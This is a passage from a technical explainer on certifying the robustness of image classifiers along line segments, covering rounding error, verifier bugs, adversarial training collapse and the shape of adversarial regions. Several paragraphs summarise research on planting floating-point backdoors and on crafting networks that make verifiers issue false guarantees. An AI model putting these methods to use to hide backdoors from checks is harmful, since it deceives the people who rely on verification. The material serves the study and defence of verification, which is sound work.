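In any network, the radius shrinks to zero as the end of the interval approaches the crossing, because the margin is continuous and is zero there. Computing the radius at each position from the margin at that position, instead of from the smallest margin on the interval, gives a tube that tapers. This tube still has radius 0.177 around the clean image, even if the interval ends at 0.374.

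The margins at the ends of the linear pieces give μ. Finding K is harder because it must also hold at points off the line, and the margin's slope along the segment can be far too small to use as K. For example, the earlier margin 1 − 4|x1 − x2| has zero slope along the diagonal, but the label changes at a distance of only 0.177 from it.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, compute a valid K for each pair of classes by multiplying together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. For the last layer, they use the length of the difference between the two classes' rows of weights. In the two-pixel network, the first layer stretches differences by at most √6 and the last row, (−4, 8, −8), has length 12. The product is about 29.4, roughly five times the true K, so the radius on [0, 0.3]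 drops from 0.106 to 0.02.

Such overestimates multiply in deep networks. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that simple textbook formulas overestimate the stretch of each hidden layer by a factor of 4 to 16, and the product over all layers by a factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰. A slower, iterative calculation avoids most of this error. A much smaller K may also suffice, because it only has to hold near the images in question, not over the whole pixel space.

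Tubes have volume, so in principle finitely many can cover a ball. This may be practical for images with two pixels, but not for images with 784. Even a tube half as wide as the ball, running from its centre to its edge, fills less than 10⁻²³⁰ of the ball's volume.

### Blends and image files

An image file stores only whole brightness levels, but most points on the segment have fractional ones. If one pixel changes by 4 levels along the segment and another by 6, the first has a whole value at every quarter of the way and the second at every sixth, so both are whole only at the endpoints and the midpoint. If any pixel changes by a single level, a file can store only the two endpoints. FGSM segments are an exception. With a step of 8 levels and no clipping or zero gradients, every pixel changes by exactly 8 levels, so the segment contains nine storable images, including the endpoints.

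Saving a blend to a file moves each pixel value by up to half a level, which is 1/510 on a scale from 0 to 1. An image with n values therefore moves a total distance of at most √n/510. This is 0.055 for an MNIST digit, 0.11 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.76 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. A tube with a radius larger than this covers all the rounded blends. Some networks for small images keep the same label over a large enough distance to allow such a tube. Treating the networks as exact functions, Murray proved that the label stays the same within distance 0.3 for 96 percent of MNIST test images, and within 0.141 for 46 percent of CIFAR-10 images. These networks were specially trained to keep K small.

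A program can also check the rounded blends without a verifier, because there are few enough to test them all. A pixel that changes by 20 levels takes 21 rounded values along the segment. If all 784 pixels of a digit change by 20 levels, the rounded blend changes at most 15,680 times, so there are at most 15,681 images to test. Testing real-valued blends this way could miss an error between two tested points, because there are infinitely many blends. A proof for the real-valued segment is more useful when the network receives images that other software has resized or brightened without rounding them to whole levels.

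### The ideal network and the program that runs it

A soundness proof treats the network as exact, but the deployed program rounds after nearly every operation. Computed from left to right in 32-bit floating point, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. The program's margin therefore differs a little from the exact network's, and the difference can depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

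Let E be an upper bound on the difference between the two margins. If μ is greater than E, the program gives the correct label to every blend in the interval that its number format can represent. If E also bounds the difference at points off the line, the tube bound still applies, with radius (μ − E)/K. Murray's method for balls uses the same idea, but it subtracts an error term twice, once for the clean image and once for the rest of the ball, because it starts from the program's own margin at the clean image.

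Without an allowance for rounding error, a proof can be wrong for the program. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, darkened an image until MIPVerify, a complete verifier, could only just prove robustness in a ball around it. They then took the image in that ball with the smallest margin and made random changes of at most 0.0000002 to patches of it. These changes made the program mislabel images that MIPVerify had proved it would label correctly. Each implementation needed its own changes because different ways of computing the same layer round differently.

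Murray searched on adversarial segments. Starting from a test image, the search used DeepFool to cross the boundary and then bisected the line back towards the test image. It looked for a point where the certifier of Tobler and colleagues, which computes in exact fractions, guaranteed a constant label within some radius although the program changed its label inside that radius. The search found 30 such cases for each of three networks in each number format:

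| Number format | Radii of the false guarantees |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | about 0.0004 to 0.009 |
| 32-bit | about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 64-bit | about 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

In the usual 32-bit format, these radii are far too small to matter for most purposes. A second search found no errors among storable images at the radii people use, such as 0.3 for MNIST.

The result changes if an attacker supplies the network. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and adjusted the output layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, but in 32-bit arithmetic the huge intermediate values leave large rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent. The certifier still approved 9,549 test images, but for 24 of them the search found a storable image within distance 0.3 that got a different label. The same trick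 produced 204 false guarantees on a network for pictures of clothing and 370 on the CIFAR-10 network. It should produce false guarantees about segments just as easily, because the margins in exact arithmetic stay nearly the same.

Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on how the computer does arithmetic. They added a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ to an MNIST network and used its output to switch a backdoor on or off. The network classified 98.11 percent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another backdoor depended on the order of addition. In one software library on a graphics card, accuracy was 0.11 percent when the network processed images one at a time and 98.11 percent when it processed them in batches of ten. The researchers tested eight verifiers in ten set-ups. All ten set-ups missed the precision backdoor,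 and six missed the order backdoor.

When Murray's check was corrected to allow for rounding, the share of MNIST images with a guarantee fell only from 95.74 to 95.50 percent, and the check took a few milliseconds per image. On CIFAR-10 the share fell from 46 to 19 percent, though measuring the rounding error against a 64-bit run raised it to 33 percent. A version of DeepPoly that allows for 32-bit rounding did worse. On four of the five networks in Murray's comparison, it verified between 1 and 70 percent of the correctly labelled images that it could verify in exact arithmetic.

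Another approach is to verify the program's code directly. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, gave eight general-purpose software verifiers 912 problems in the C language, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools answered 11 percent correctly and 3 percent incorrectly, and reached no verdict on the rest. These tools are not yet a practical option for image classifiers. While preparing the problems, Manino and colleagues also found that for 2 of 208 properties that ordinary network verifiers had refuted, none of the counterexamples still worked in the C code.

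### When a verifier declares a false property true

Apart from rounding, the verifier may contain a bug. Running the network on a false counterexample easily exposes it, but a false proof can go unnoticed. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the organisers generally don't know the right answers. A correct verdict earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, but the organisers can penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

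*SoundnessBench* fills this gap with problems whose answers are known to be "false". It trained 26 small networks to mislabel chosen inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else nearby, and kept the 206 planted errors that strong attacks, including PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, failed to find. In the two networks examined more closely, the planted errors lay very near the decision boundary, at an average distance of 0.00026 in a box of radius 0.5 and 0.00073 in a box of radius 0.2. Short stretches of wrong labels on a segment would be similarly hard for an attack to find.

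Three well-known verifiers declared some of these false properties true. On one network with nine planted errors, α,β-CROWN wrongly verified all nine false properties when it split on neurons and six when it split the input range. NeuralSAT made the same kind of mistake. Both relied on a library that assumed the patches in average-pooling layers never overlap, an error the developers have since fixed. The 2023 version of Marabou was wrong on 29 of 30 problems across three other networks, and the cause is still unknown. The 2024 version, which doesn't support two of those networks, verified no false properties in this test, and neither did a fourth verifier, PyRAT.

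Passing the test is only weak evidence that a verifier is sound. When the developers deliberately made the bounds in two verifiers too narrow, the first false proof appeared only after they had shrunk the bounds by 26 to 50 percent, depending on the network and the verifier. A test for segments could be more sensitive. The three-ReLU margin from the beginning, which is wrong only between 0.645 and 0.655, shows how to build a network with an error of any chosen width and depth at a known position.

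### Narrow windows near a boundary

If the images come from files, pixel rounding matters most for the VGG windows, which cover one or two ten-millionths of a DeepFool segment. If these segments are as short as DeepFool's on GoogLeNet, at 0.19 percent of the image's length as a vector, a mid-grey photograph changes by about a quarter of a brightness level per pixel over the whole segment. Saving a blend from position 0.97 would then return most pixels to their values in the clean image. The window almost certainly contains no image that can be stored exactly, and its tube would have to be much wider than the segment is long to guarantee covering the rounded images.

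Bugs in the verifier matter less for windows this short, since running the network at both ends would expose most false proofs. Rounding inside the network matters only very close to a crossing. Murray's largest 32-bit radius, 2 × 10⁻⁶, is about five millionths of a segment that short, which is about 0.37 long for such a photograph. More than 20 of the wider windows would fit into that distance, so a proof for a window that close to the crossing might not hold for the program. The windows at 0.96 and 0.97 are probably about 2,000 times as far from the crossing or more, although VGG networks add up many more numbers than Murray's and may round less accurately. Running the network in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic at the ends of a window would give a rough estimate of E to compare with the margin.

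## How often the label changes along a segment

A ReLU network's label can change more than once along a segment, as in the worked example with three crossings. A correct label at position 0.6 therefore doesn't guarantee a correct label at every position between there and the clean image. It would if the label changed only once, from correct to wrong.

Testing the label at the two ends shows only whether the number of crossings is odd or even. It is odd if the label is correct at the clean image and wrong at the other end, and even if the label is correct at both ends. The segment property holds on the full interval only if there are no crossings and the margin never touches zero.

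### Bisection finds a crossing, but not always the first

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes an attack on systems that reveal only the label, not the scores. The attack is built around a binary search, which keeps two positions on the segment, one with a correct label and one with a wrong label, starting with 0 and 1. The search tests the midpoint and uses it to replace whichever position has the same kind of label, so there is always at least one crossing between the two. When they are close enough, the search returns the one with the wrong label.

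When the attack measures straight-line distance, the search stops once the gap is below d^(−3/2), where d is the number of values in the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the gap must fall below about 1/170,000, which takes 18 tests. Scanning the whole segment at that spacing would take about 170,000 tests.

The search is fast because it discards half of the remaining interval at each step without examining that half. As a result, the quick search on the haze lines missed the first error for the truck.

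This does little harm to an attacker. HopSkipJumpAttack needs a point near the boundary because its estimate of the gradient's direction is only valid there, and any crossing works. The image it returns does fool the network. But the distance from the clean image to that image is only an upper limit on the distance to the first error along the line, and anyone who assumes that the label is correct at every point in between overestimates the network's robustness.

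Later attacks of this type search for the direction in which an error is closest. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary radius of a direction as the smallest radius at which the ray reaches the adversarial region, which is the first crossing. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes finding a ray's radius by binary search, which is sure to find the first crossing only if there is just one. An earlier attack, from *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018), reduces the risk of missing the first crossing by scanning the ray in small steps before the binary search. This finds the first crossing unless an earlier stretch of wrong labels fits between two steps.

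### Methods that establish the first crossing

ExactLine finds every crossing, including the first, and a complete verifier can narrow down the first by binary search on τ. Another way is to treat the first crossing as the solution of an optimisation problem. Chehade, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEVIS*, look for the nearest error in a given direction φ from a point c:

minimise k, subject to k > 0, z = c + kφ and m(z) ≤ 0.

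If c = x and φ = x' − x, then k is the position α along the segment, and the smallest solution is the first position where the property fails. The paper compares the correct class with one other class, so checking against all classes would require solving the problem once for each other class and taking the smallest solution.

The solver also needs the network as a set of constraints. Each ReLU gets a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and a constant M larger than any value that can occur:

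out ≥ 0, out ≥ in, out ≤ in + M(1 − a), out ≤ M · a.

These constraints force the output to equal the input if a is 1 and to be zero if a is 0. This is a mixed-integer program, and an exact solver proves that no smaller k satisfies the constraints. Chehade and colleagues rely on this proof when they build a region of verified balls, because every point closer to c in that direction must be free of errors.

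They used the exact version on networks with fewer than 100 neurons. For image classifiers with 894 neurons, they replaced most of the 0-or-1 variables with a smooth condition and used a solver that can stop at a local optimum. On the related problem of finding the nearest misclassified point in any direction, this cut the time from 10.5 to 1.3 seconds for MNIST and from 17.5 to 6.0 seconds for CIFAR-10, with an error of at most 0.004. But on a segment, every position where the label turns from correct to wrong is a local optimum, because a slightly larger k is worse and a slightly smaller one is not allowed, since the label there is still correct. The faster version could therefore return a later crossing instead of the first, as bisection can. It is guaranteed to find the best solution only if the pattern of on and off neurons meets certain conditions.

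Bisection needs an endpoint with a wrong label, but ExactLine and the optimisation problem do not, so they can also be used when a network labels both ends of a segment correctly but mislabels points between them.

### Networks that fail only on the shorter steps

The best-documented networks of this kind come from adversarial training, in which each step computes adversarial examples for a batch of images and adjusts the network to label them correctly. Computing the examples with PGD is slow, so many researchers use FGSM, which takes a single step. Partway through such training, accuracy against PGD can suddenly drop to almost zero while accuracy against FGSM rises, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, showed that starting FGSM from a random point near the image, a remedy others had proposed,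 does not prevent it.

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and examined its labels along the FGSM direction. They limited the change to any pixel value to 8 brightness levels out of 255. In one example, the collapsed network correctly labelled a picture of a dog and the copy altered by a full step to this limit, but mislabelled copies altered by shorter steps in the same direction.

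One study tested 100 positions along the FGSM segment of each image that the network labels correctly at both ends. "Distortion" is the share of these images with a wrong label at one or more of those positions. In training with random-start FGSM, distortion appeared in epoch 22 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), the same epoch in which accuracy against seven-step PGD dropped sharply. Distortion disappeared from epoch 45 to 72, and the network was robust again. Then distortion returned, and the network never recovered. Training on multi-step attacks produced no measured distortion at any time.

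The final test results show how misleading the endpoints can be. Averaged over three runs, the collapsed networks correctly labelled 84.5 percent of clean test images and 95.1 percent of the FGSM images. When Kim and colleagues attacked only the correctly labelled images, accuracy was 84.4 percent, so nearly every image labelled correctly at position 0 was also labelled correctly at position 1. But accuracy against 50-step PGD was 0.1 percent.

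Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, measured accuracy at points along the FGSM segments of a similar network. Before the collapse, in epoch 13, accuracy fell as the step got longer, as expected. Two epochs later, it was lowest at about 20 percent of the full step and rose from there to the end. The full step was 8 levels per pixel, so the low point was at a change of about 1.6 levels. An image file can store a change of 1 or 2 levels, so some of these errors probably occur on images that can be stored in a file.

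*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) provoked a collapse by raising the step size to 14 levels. The network's error on an image was then highest in the middle of the allowed range of changes rather than at its edge. Images on which the network had large gradients set off the collapse first. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) found the same pattern in a network trained with FGSM, which mislabels a stretch of points inside the range. A network trained to behave almost linearly around each image had no such stretch.

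### Why training on the full step permits this

FGSM treats the network's error as a linear function of the image. If that were accurate, the error would grow steadily along the FGSM direction and be highest at the full step, so training the network to classify that point correctly would also make it classify the rest of the segment correctly. When the error is not linear, training does not directly control the points in between, because the training examples include only the far end of the segment.

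An invented example with two classes shows the gap. Suppose the margin along the FGSM direction is 1 − 1.6α, so that it is −0.6 at the far end and the label there is wrong. Training must raise this value. One way is to flatten the slope, which gives 1 − 0.4α and makes the whole segment correct. Another is to add a bend near the end:

m(α) = 1 − 1.6α + 6 · ReLU(α − 0.8).

Both networks have a margin of 1 at the clean image and 0.6 at the adversarial example, so they do equally well in training. But the second network gives the wrong label between positions 0.625 and about 0.864 on the segment.

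FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change to the image, so the pattern of the change can also reveal that label, clearly at the full step but only faintly at shorter ones. This would explain why the collapsed networks were more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. It also fits the comparison that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* between the collapse and a backdoor, where a network responds to a trigger hidden in the image. They report finding triggers in collapsed networks that distinguish one class from another.

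### Training on points inside the segment

To fix this, Kim and colleagues test a small number, c, of evenly spaced points on each segment during training, at positions 1/c, 2/c and so on up to 1. The network trains on the first point it labels wrongly, or on the full step if it labels them all correctly. In the invented example, c = 2 would miss the mislabeled stretch because the label is correct at 0.5 and 1, but c = 3 would find it at 2/3.

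The tests are cheap because they only run the network forwards and need no gradients. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 test images, as percentages labelled correctly:

| Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 84.5 | 95.1 | 0.1 | 3.2 hours |
| Points inside the segment, c = 3 | 87.7 | 50.5 | 33.9 | 3.9 hours |
| PGD, 2 steps | 86.6 | 49.7 | 36.0 | 4.5 hours |
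| PGD, 7 steps | 84.4 | 51.5 | 40.5 | 11.1 hours |

The new method avoided the collapse, and Kim and colleagues measured no distortion throughout training. To test whether shorter steps alone would have been enough, they also ran FGSM with the same limit for every image, set in each epoch to the average size of the changes their method had made. The network still collapsed. The benefit therefore came from choosing the length separately for each image, according to where its label first goes wrong.

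On Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes and larger images, random-start FGSM training again ended at 0.0 percent accuracy against 50-step PGD. Training with c = 3 reached 7.8 percent, compared with 10.3 percent for two-step PGD training.

Other fast training methods have since outperformed Kim and colleagues' method. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, lists results from *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares 21 fast training methods under the same conditions. Against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, networks trained by Kim and colleagues' method labelled 38.3 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Plain FGSM training reached 37.3 percent, because the benchmark uses the network from its best epoch against PGD, which can come before a collapse. The best fast methods reach about 50 percent. Removing wrong stretches from FGSM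 segments evidently prevents a collapse but does little to make a network robust in other directions.

### Whether the wrong stretch causes the collapse

Kim and colleagues suggest that the distorted boundary may be the reason for the collapse. The epochs in which distortion appeared and disappeared support this, but an epoch contains hundreds of training steps, and Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found a different order when they looked more closely. They restarted a network shortly before its collapse and tested it during the next 784 batches:

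| Batches | Accuracy against PGD | Labels along the FGSM segment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 140 | still robust | longer steps cause more errors |
| 140 to 392 | falls to zero | accuracy rises to nearly the same level at all tested lengths |
| 392 to 784 | zero | accuracy at 20 percent of the step falls |

In the middle stage, the network became less robust while its labels along the FGSM direction improved. The mislabeled stretches appeared afterwards, so in this run, at least, they were a consequence of the collapse, not its cause. Unlike Kim and colleagues, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli used FGSM without a random start, so the order may depend on the details of training.

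Pan's measurements are consistent with this middle stage. In a network trained with plain FGSM, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44 to 11 percent within 100 batches, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73 to 80 percent. Over the same batches, the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions dropped from 0.82 to 0, so the two had become perpendicular and the FGSM segment no longer led towards the errors that PGD found. The images with the smallest margins tended to lose their robustness first.

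Pan explains the collapse as a drift in the network's weights. Along a straight line from the averaged weights, which stayed robust, to the collapsed ones, the training objective changed by at most 7.5 percent, but 69 to 77 percent of the robustness disappeared. The objective therefore did almost nothing to push the weights back. Pan resets the weights to their running average when accuracy against PGD on held-out images drops by more than 8 points. Combined with a stronger training objective, the resets gave 50.5 percent accuracy against AutoAttack and no collapse in four runs, whereas half of the runs without resets collapsed.

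*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) offers another explanation. It found that a collapsed network had lost almost all of the features it had previously used for more than one class. Neither this explanation nor Pan's depends on the network misclassifying a stretch of points inside the FGSM segment.

A collapse can also happen without any such stretch. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained a network on a single step of DeepFool, which chooses a separate length for each image. Accuracy against PGD began to fall at about epoch 36 and reached zero at about epoch 65, but longer steps along the DeepFool direction were always more harmful than shorter ones. Instead, DeepFool's steps became too short to fool the network. A check of those segments could succeed on most images even though the network had no robustness left.

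### Directions designed to change the label many times

Adversarial training produces extra crossings by accident, but an attacker can also design a direction with many label changes. *Multi-attacks* treats each multiple of the alteration P as a separate image with its own target class. The method adds up the network's errors for all the targets and adjusts P by gradient descent to reduce the sum. In one example, *Multi-attacks* starts from a picture that the network labels "container ship" and finds a P whose first ten multiples get the classes 0, 100, 200, up to 900.

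The same method can also hold a label constant. For a picture of a red-breasted merganser (a bird), the optimisation required the class "nematode" (a kind of worm) at every multiple of P from 1 to 60. The network gave that label at all of them, and at larger multiples up to about 160.

These lines have fewer crossings (changes between a correct label and a wrong one) than label changes. The label changes ten times along the second line, but if the container ship label is correct, all ten target classes are wrong, so the margin may become negative once and stay negative. Alternating the correct class with wrong ones would produce many crossings. The method allows this in principle, but the published examples don't include it.

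The examples show that a straight line can pass through many classes in an order chosen beforehand. They don't show how often this happens on segments from ordinary attacks, because the optimisation searched for these unusual directions. The haze study is better evidence on frequency, although its lines don't end in adversarial examples. In that study, the quick search missed an earlier error on only one image.

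### What a check of the whole segment would catch

For the collapsed networks, checking the whole FGSM segment would find wrong labels on many images that are classified correctly at both ends, and the first label change would show how small a perturbation is enough to fool the network. But the check would come too late to catch the middle stage in Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's run, and it could miss the DeepFool collapse. A wrong label inside the segment is therefore a clear warning, but a verified FGSM segment is weak evidence that the network resists other attacks.

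Almost all the evidence on extra crossings comes from sampling. Kim and colleagues tested 100 positions per segment, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tested selected fractions of the step, and *Multi-attacks* plotted class probabilities along its lines. These samples are enough to show that extra crossings exist. The true distortion can't be lower than the measured value, because testing more points can't remove the wrong labels already found.

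The reports of zero distortion are less certain, because a stretch with the wrong label could lie between two tested positions if it is narrower than a hundredth of the segment. Nobody appears to have run an exact method on these networks. The ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has roughly half a million ReLUs, many more than the CIFAR-10 networks on which ExactLine took seconds, so memory could be a problem. But FGSM segments are short and should cross relatively few linear pieces, so it may be practical to check at least some of them exactly.

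## What segments show about the shape of adversarial regions

If the margin changed linearly between the clean image and the adversarial example, the segment property would need almost no checking. The margin would cross zero once, going from positive to negative, and its values at the two ends would determine where. A well-known explanation of adversarial examples comes close to assuming this linearity.

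Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around an image, which lets tiny changes to many pixels add up. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still presents the calculation for a linear score as the cleanest explanation of why adversarial examples are more than numerical accidents. In a linear classifier with two classes, the adversarial region would simply be everything on the far side of a flat boundary.

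### Counting linear pieces toward an FGSM image

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this explanation with ExactLine. They took it to mean that an image and its FGSM copy lie on the same linear piece, so that the segment between them has no breakpoints. For each test image, they made an FGSM copy that the network labelled differently, then divided the number of linear pieces on the segment between the two by its length. They repeated this for a copy changed by the same amount in a random direction.

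In one example, a CIFAR-10 picture of a bird, the segment to the FGSM copy had 213 pieces per unit of length, and the network labelled that copy a cat. A segment in a random direction had 129 pieces per unit of length, and the label stayed "bird". The table shows the number of pieces per unit of length toward FGSM copies divided by the number in random directions. Each entry is the median, with the interquartile range in brackets.

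| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.36 (0.99 to 1.76) | 1.78 (1.60 to 2.02) |
| DiffAI | 0.98 (0.92 to 1.38) | 1.67 (1.47 to 2.03) |
| PGD | 1.22 (0.97 to 1.51) | 1.84 (1.65 to 2.10) |

The PGD networks learned from adversarial examples. DiffAI instead computes bounds on a network's outputs over a whole region around each training image and adjusts the network until the bounds prove the label correct.

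The strict version of the linear explanation is clearly false for these networks, since the segments cross many linear pieces. FGSM segments are consistently denser than random ones on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST about a quarter of them are no denser, and for the DiffAI network the median shows no difference. The counts may also be somewhat too high, because ExactLine's list of breakpoints isn't always the shortest possible, as Sotoudeh and Thakur note. This should matter less for the ratios, because it affects both the FGSM and random counts.

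The extra pieces may only reflect where the segments end. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) cites experiments in which trained networks became flat near the data and their breakpoints concentrated around the decision boundaries. An FGSM segment that fools the network has to cross such a boundary, while a random segment of the same length usually stays away from it. The FGSM segment would therefore meet more breakpoints even if the breakpoints had nothing to do with the network's vulnerability.

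### Many breakpoints, but perhaps a nearly straight margin

A margin can have many breakpoints and still be almost straight. Suppose it starts at 1 and its slope alternates between −1.9 and −2.1 over a thousand equal pieces. It stays within 0.0001 of the straight line 1 − 2α and crosses zero once, at α = 0.5. The number of pieces would therefore greatly overstate how non-linear this margin is.

Sotoudeh and Thakur recognise this problem and write that the explanation needs only a reasonably constant gradient along the segment, even if the segment crosses several pieces. They compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradient on every other piece and averaged the errors, giving longer pieces more weight. The mean error over all the images they tested was above 250 percent.

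That is strong evidence against one linear approximation for the whole neighbourhood of the segment, but it doesn't settle whether the margin is nearly straight on the segment itself. A gradient has one component for every pixel value, and the margin's slope along the segment depends only on the part of the gradient that points along it. An invented network with two pixels shows the difference:

m = 1 − 2x1 + ReLU(0.1x1 + 6x2 − 0.05).

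On the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0), the ReLU switches on at position 0.5. The gradient of the margin goes from (−2, 0) to (−1.9, 6) there, a change of 300 percent, but the margin's slope along the segment only goes from −2 to −1.9. The linear prediction for the margin at (1, 0) is −1, and the true value is −0.95.

A large error in the gradient can have even less effect on the slope along a segment when the space has many dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if the change in the gradient had a random direction, only about 1/55 of its length would typically lie along the segment. An error of 250 percent in the gradient would then change the slope by less than 5 percent of the gradient's length. The changes on real FGSM segments may not have random directions, so their effect on the slope could be much larger.

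A direct test would compare the margin with a straight line. ExactLine already computes the breakpoint values this test needs, but Sotoudeh and Thakur report only the gradient error. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses a similar measure, the sum of squared differences between the correct class's score along the FGSM direction and a straight line.

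### How far the linear prediction holds

*How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026) measures how far one can move from a photograph before the linear prediction fails. It studies encoders, the parts of image networks that turn a picture into a list of features. It counts the prediction as failed when the features move about 5 percent more or less than predicted, or in a sufficiently different direction. It gives distances in grey levels, where one grey level is a typical change of 1 out of 255 per pixel value.

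In the seven main trained encoders, the median distance in random directions was between 0.05 and 0.31 grey levels. For most of them, this is less than the error from rounding an image to whole levels. An FGSM segment with a step of 8 levels is at least 25 times as long as any of these medians. The distance was even shorter in each encoder's most sensitive direction.

However, the features are a long list of numbers, and they can deviate from the prediction even when the margin follows it fairly well. Szymkowiak and colleagues cite a finding by Zhang and Wu that the gradient changes little between neighbouring linear regions, so one linear approximation can stay useful across many of them. They also tested DeepFool, whose first step goes just past the point where a linear approximation puts the boundary. If the network were linear, that step would always change the label, but on four ImageNet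 classifiers it did so for only 8.5 to 39.4 percent of the images. For the median image, the difference between the two scores still moved by 66 to 94 percent of the predicted amount. The linear prediction was therefore often close, but not close enough to tell which label the network would give.

The same study also tested ODIN, a method for detecting unfamiliar images. Like FGSM, ODIN takes a single step along the sign of a gradient, and ODIN's step is 0.357 grey levels long. The logarithm of the highest class probability changed in the predicted direction for at least 97.8 percent of the images, but the median change was only 31 to 64 percent of the predicted size.

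In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) measured how far images were from the decision boundary of a small network that tells ships from planes. For images very close to the boundary, a linear formula gave about half the true distance. For images farther away, its estimate could be too low by a factor of 20 or more. But when they followed the gradient's direction until the label changed, the distance was on average only 6 percent longer than the shortest they could find.

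These results fit a weaker version of the linear explanation. The gradient at the clean image indicates the direction of misclassified points well enough to explain why FGSM and DeepFool work, but it gives a poor estimate of their distance, and that estimate tends to get worse the farther away they are. The linear explanation therefore doesn't justify checking only a segment's endpoints, especially for a long FGSM segment.

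In the DeepFool test, the final change was, at the median, within 0.6 percent of the shortest change in the same direction that alters the label. The label therefore changes at position 0.994 or later on about half of these segments, rather than at 0.98, as a 2 percent overshoot suggests. Since the linear prediction tends to fall short of the boundary, DeepFool probably uses part of the overshoot to reach it. This would fit the bell pepper photograph that VGG16 still labelled correctly at 0.98999.

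### Robust training makes networks flatter, not necessarily straighter

Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared networks trained in different ways. The table gives the median number of pieces per unit of length in the normally trained network, divided by the number in the robustly trained one. A value above 1 means the robust network had fewer pieces.

| Comparison | MNIST, toward FGSM | MNIST, random | CIFAR-10, toward FGSM | CIFAR-10, random |
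|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal / DiffAI | 3.05 | 2.50 | 3.37 | 3.43 |
| Normal / PGD | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.48 | 1.51 |

Sotoudeh and Thakur summarise this as up to five times fewer pieces. That figure probably comes from the CIFAR-10 segments toward FGSM copies, where a quarter of the ratios for DiffAI were 4.94 or higher. DiffAI typically reduced the number of pieces about threefold. PGD training reduced it less on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST the PGD network had 14 to 25 percent more pieces than the normal one.

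DiffAI may reduce the number of linear pieces because it trains on bounds on the network's outputs. These bounds lose precision mainly at neurons that switch inside the region, so training on them rewards a network for having few such neurons. PGD training offers no such direct reward. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* supports a broader link between few pieces and robustness. It reports that late in training the local number of linear regions drops while robustness rises, and it derives a bound connecting the number of regions to how much the network's output varies.

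Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that adversarial training tends to make networks more linear, and describe the surroundings of images in such networks as flat. But a network's output can change very little around an image and still not change linearly. Szymkowiak and colleagues examined versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, trained on adversarial examples of increasing size. The linear prediction failed at 0.20 to 0.23 grey levels in all of them, about the same distance as without adversarial training, while the average squared length of the predicted response fell by a factor of about 1,700.

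At its peak, the true squared response was 2.6 times the predicted one in the normal network and 658 times in the robust network, which was trained on the largest changes. But the robust network's prediction was only about 1/1,700 of the normal network's, so its peak response was about 0.4 times the normal network's prediction, and its features moved less. Flatness is enough for the segment property, because a positive margin that hardly changes stays positive even if it doesn't change linearly.

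### Convex, star-shaped and connected regions

The images that a network assigns to one class form a region of pixel space. A region is convex if the segment between any two of its points stays inside it. It is star-shaped if it has at least one centre, a point whose segments to all other points in the region stay inside it. It is connected if a path inside it, straight or bent, joins any two of its points. A disc is convex, a five-pointed star is star-shaped but not convex, and a ring is connected but not star-shaped.

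If the correct class's region were convex, or star-shaped around the clean image, the label on a segment from that image could never become wrong and then correct again, so a binary search would always find the first error. Networks that collapse during FGSM training mislabel blends between two correctly labelled images, which shows that neither shape is guaranteed.

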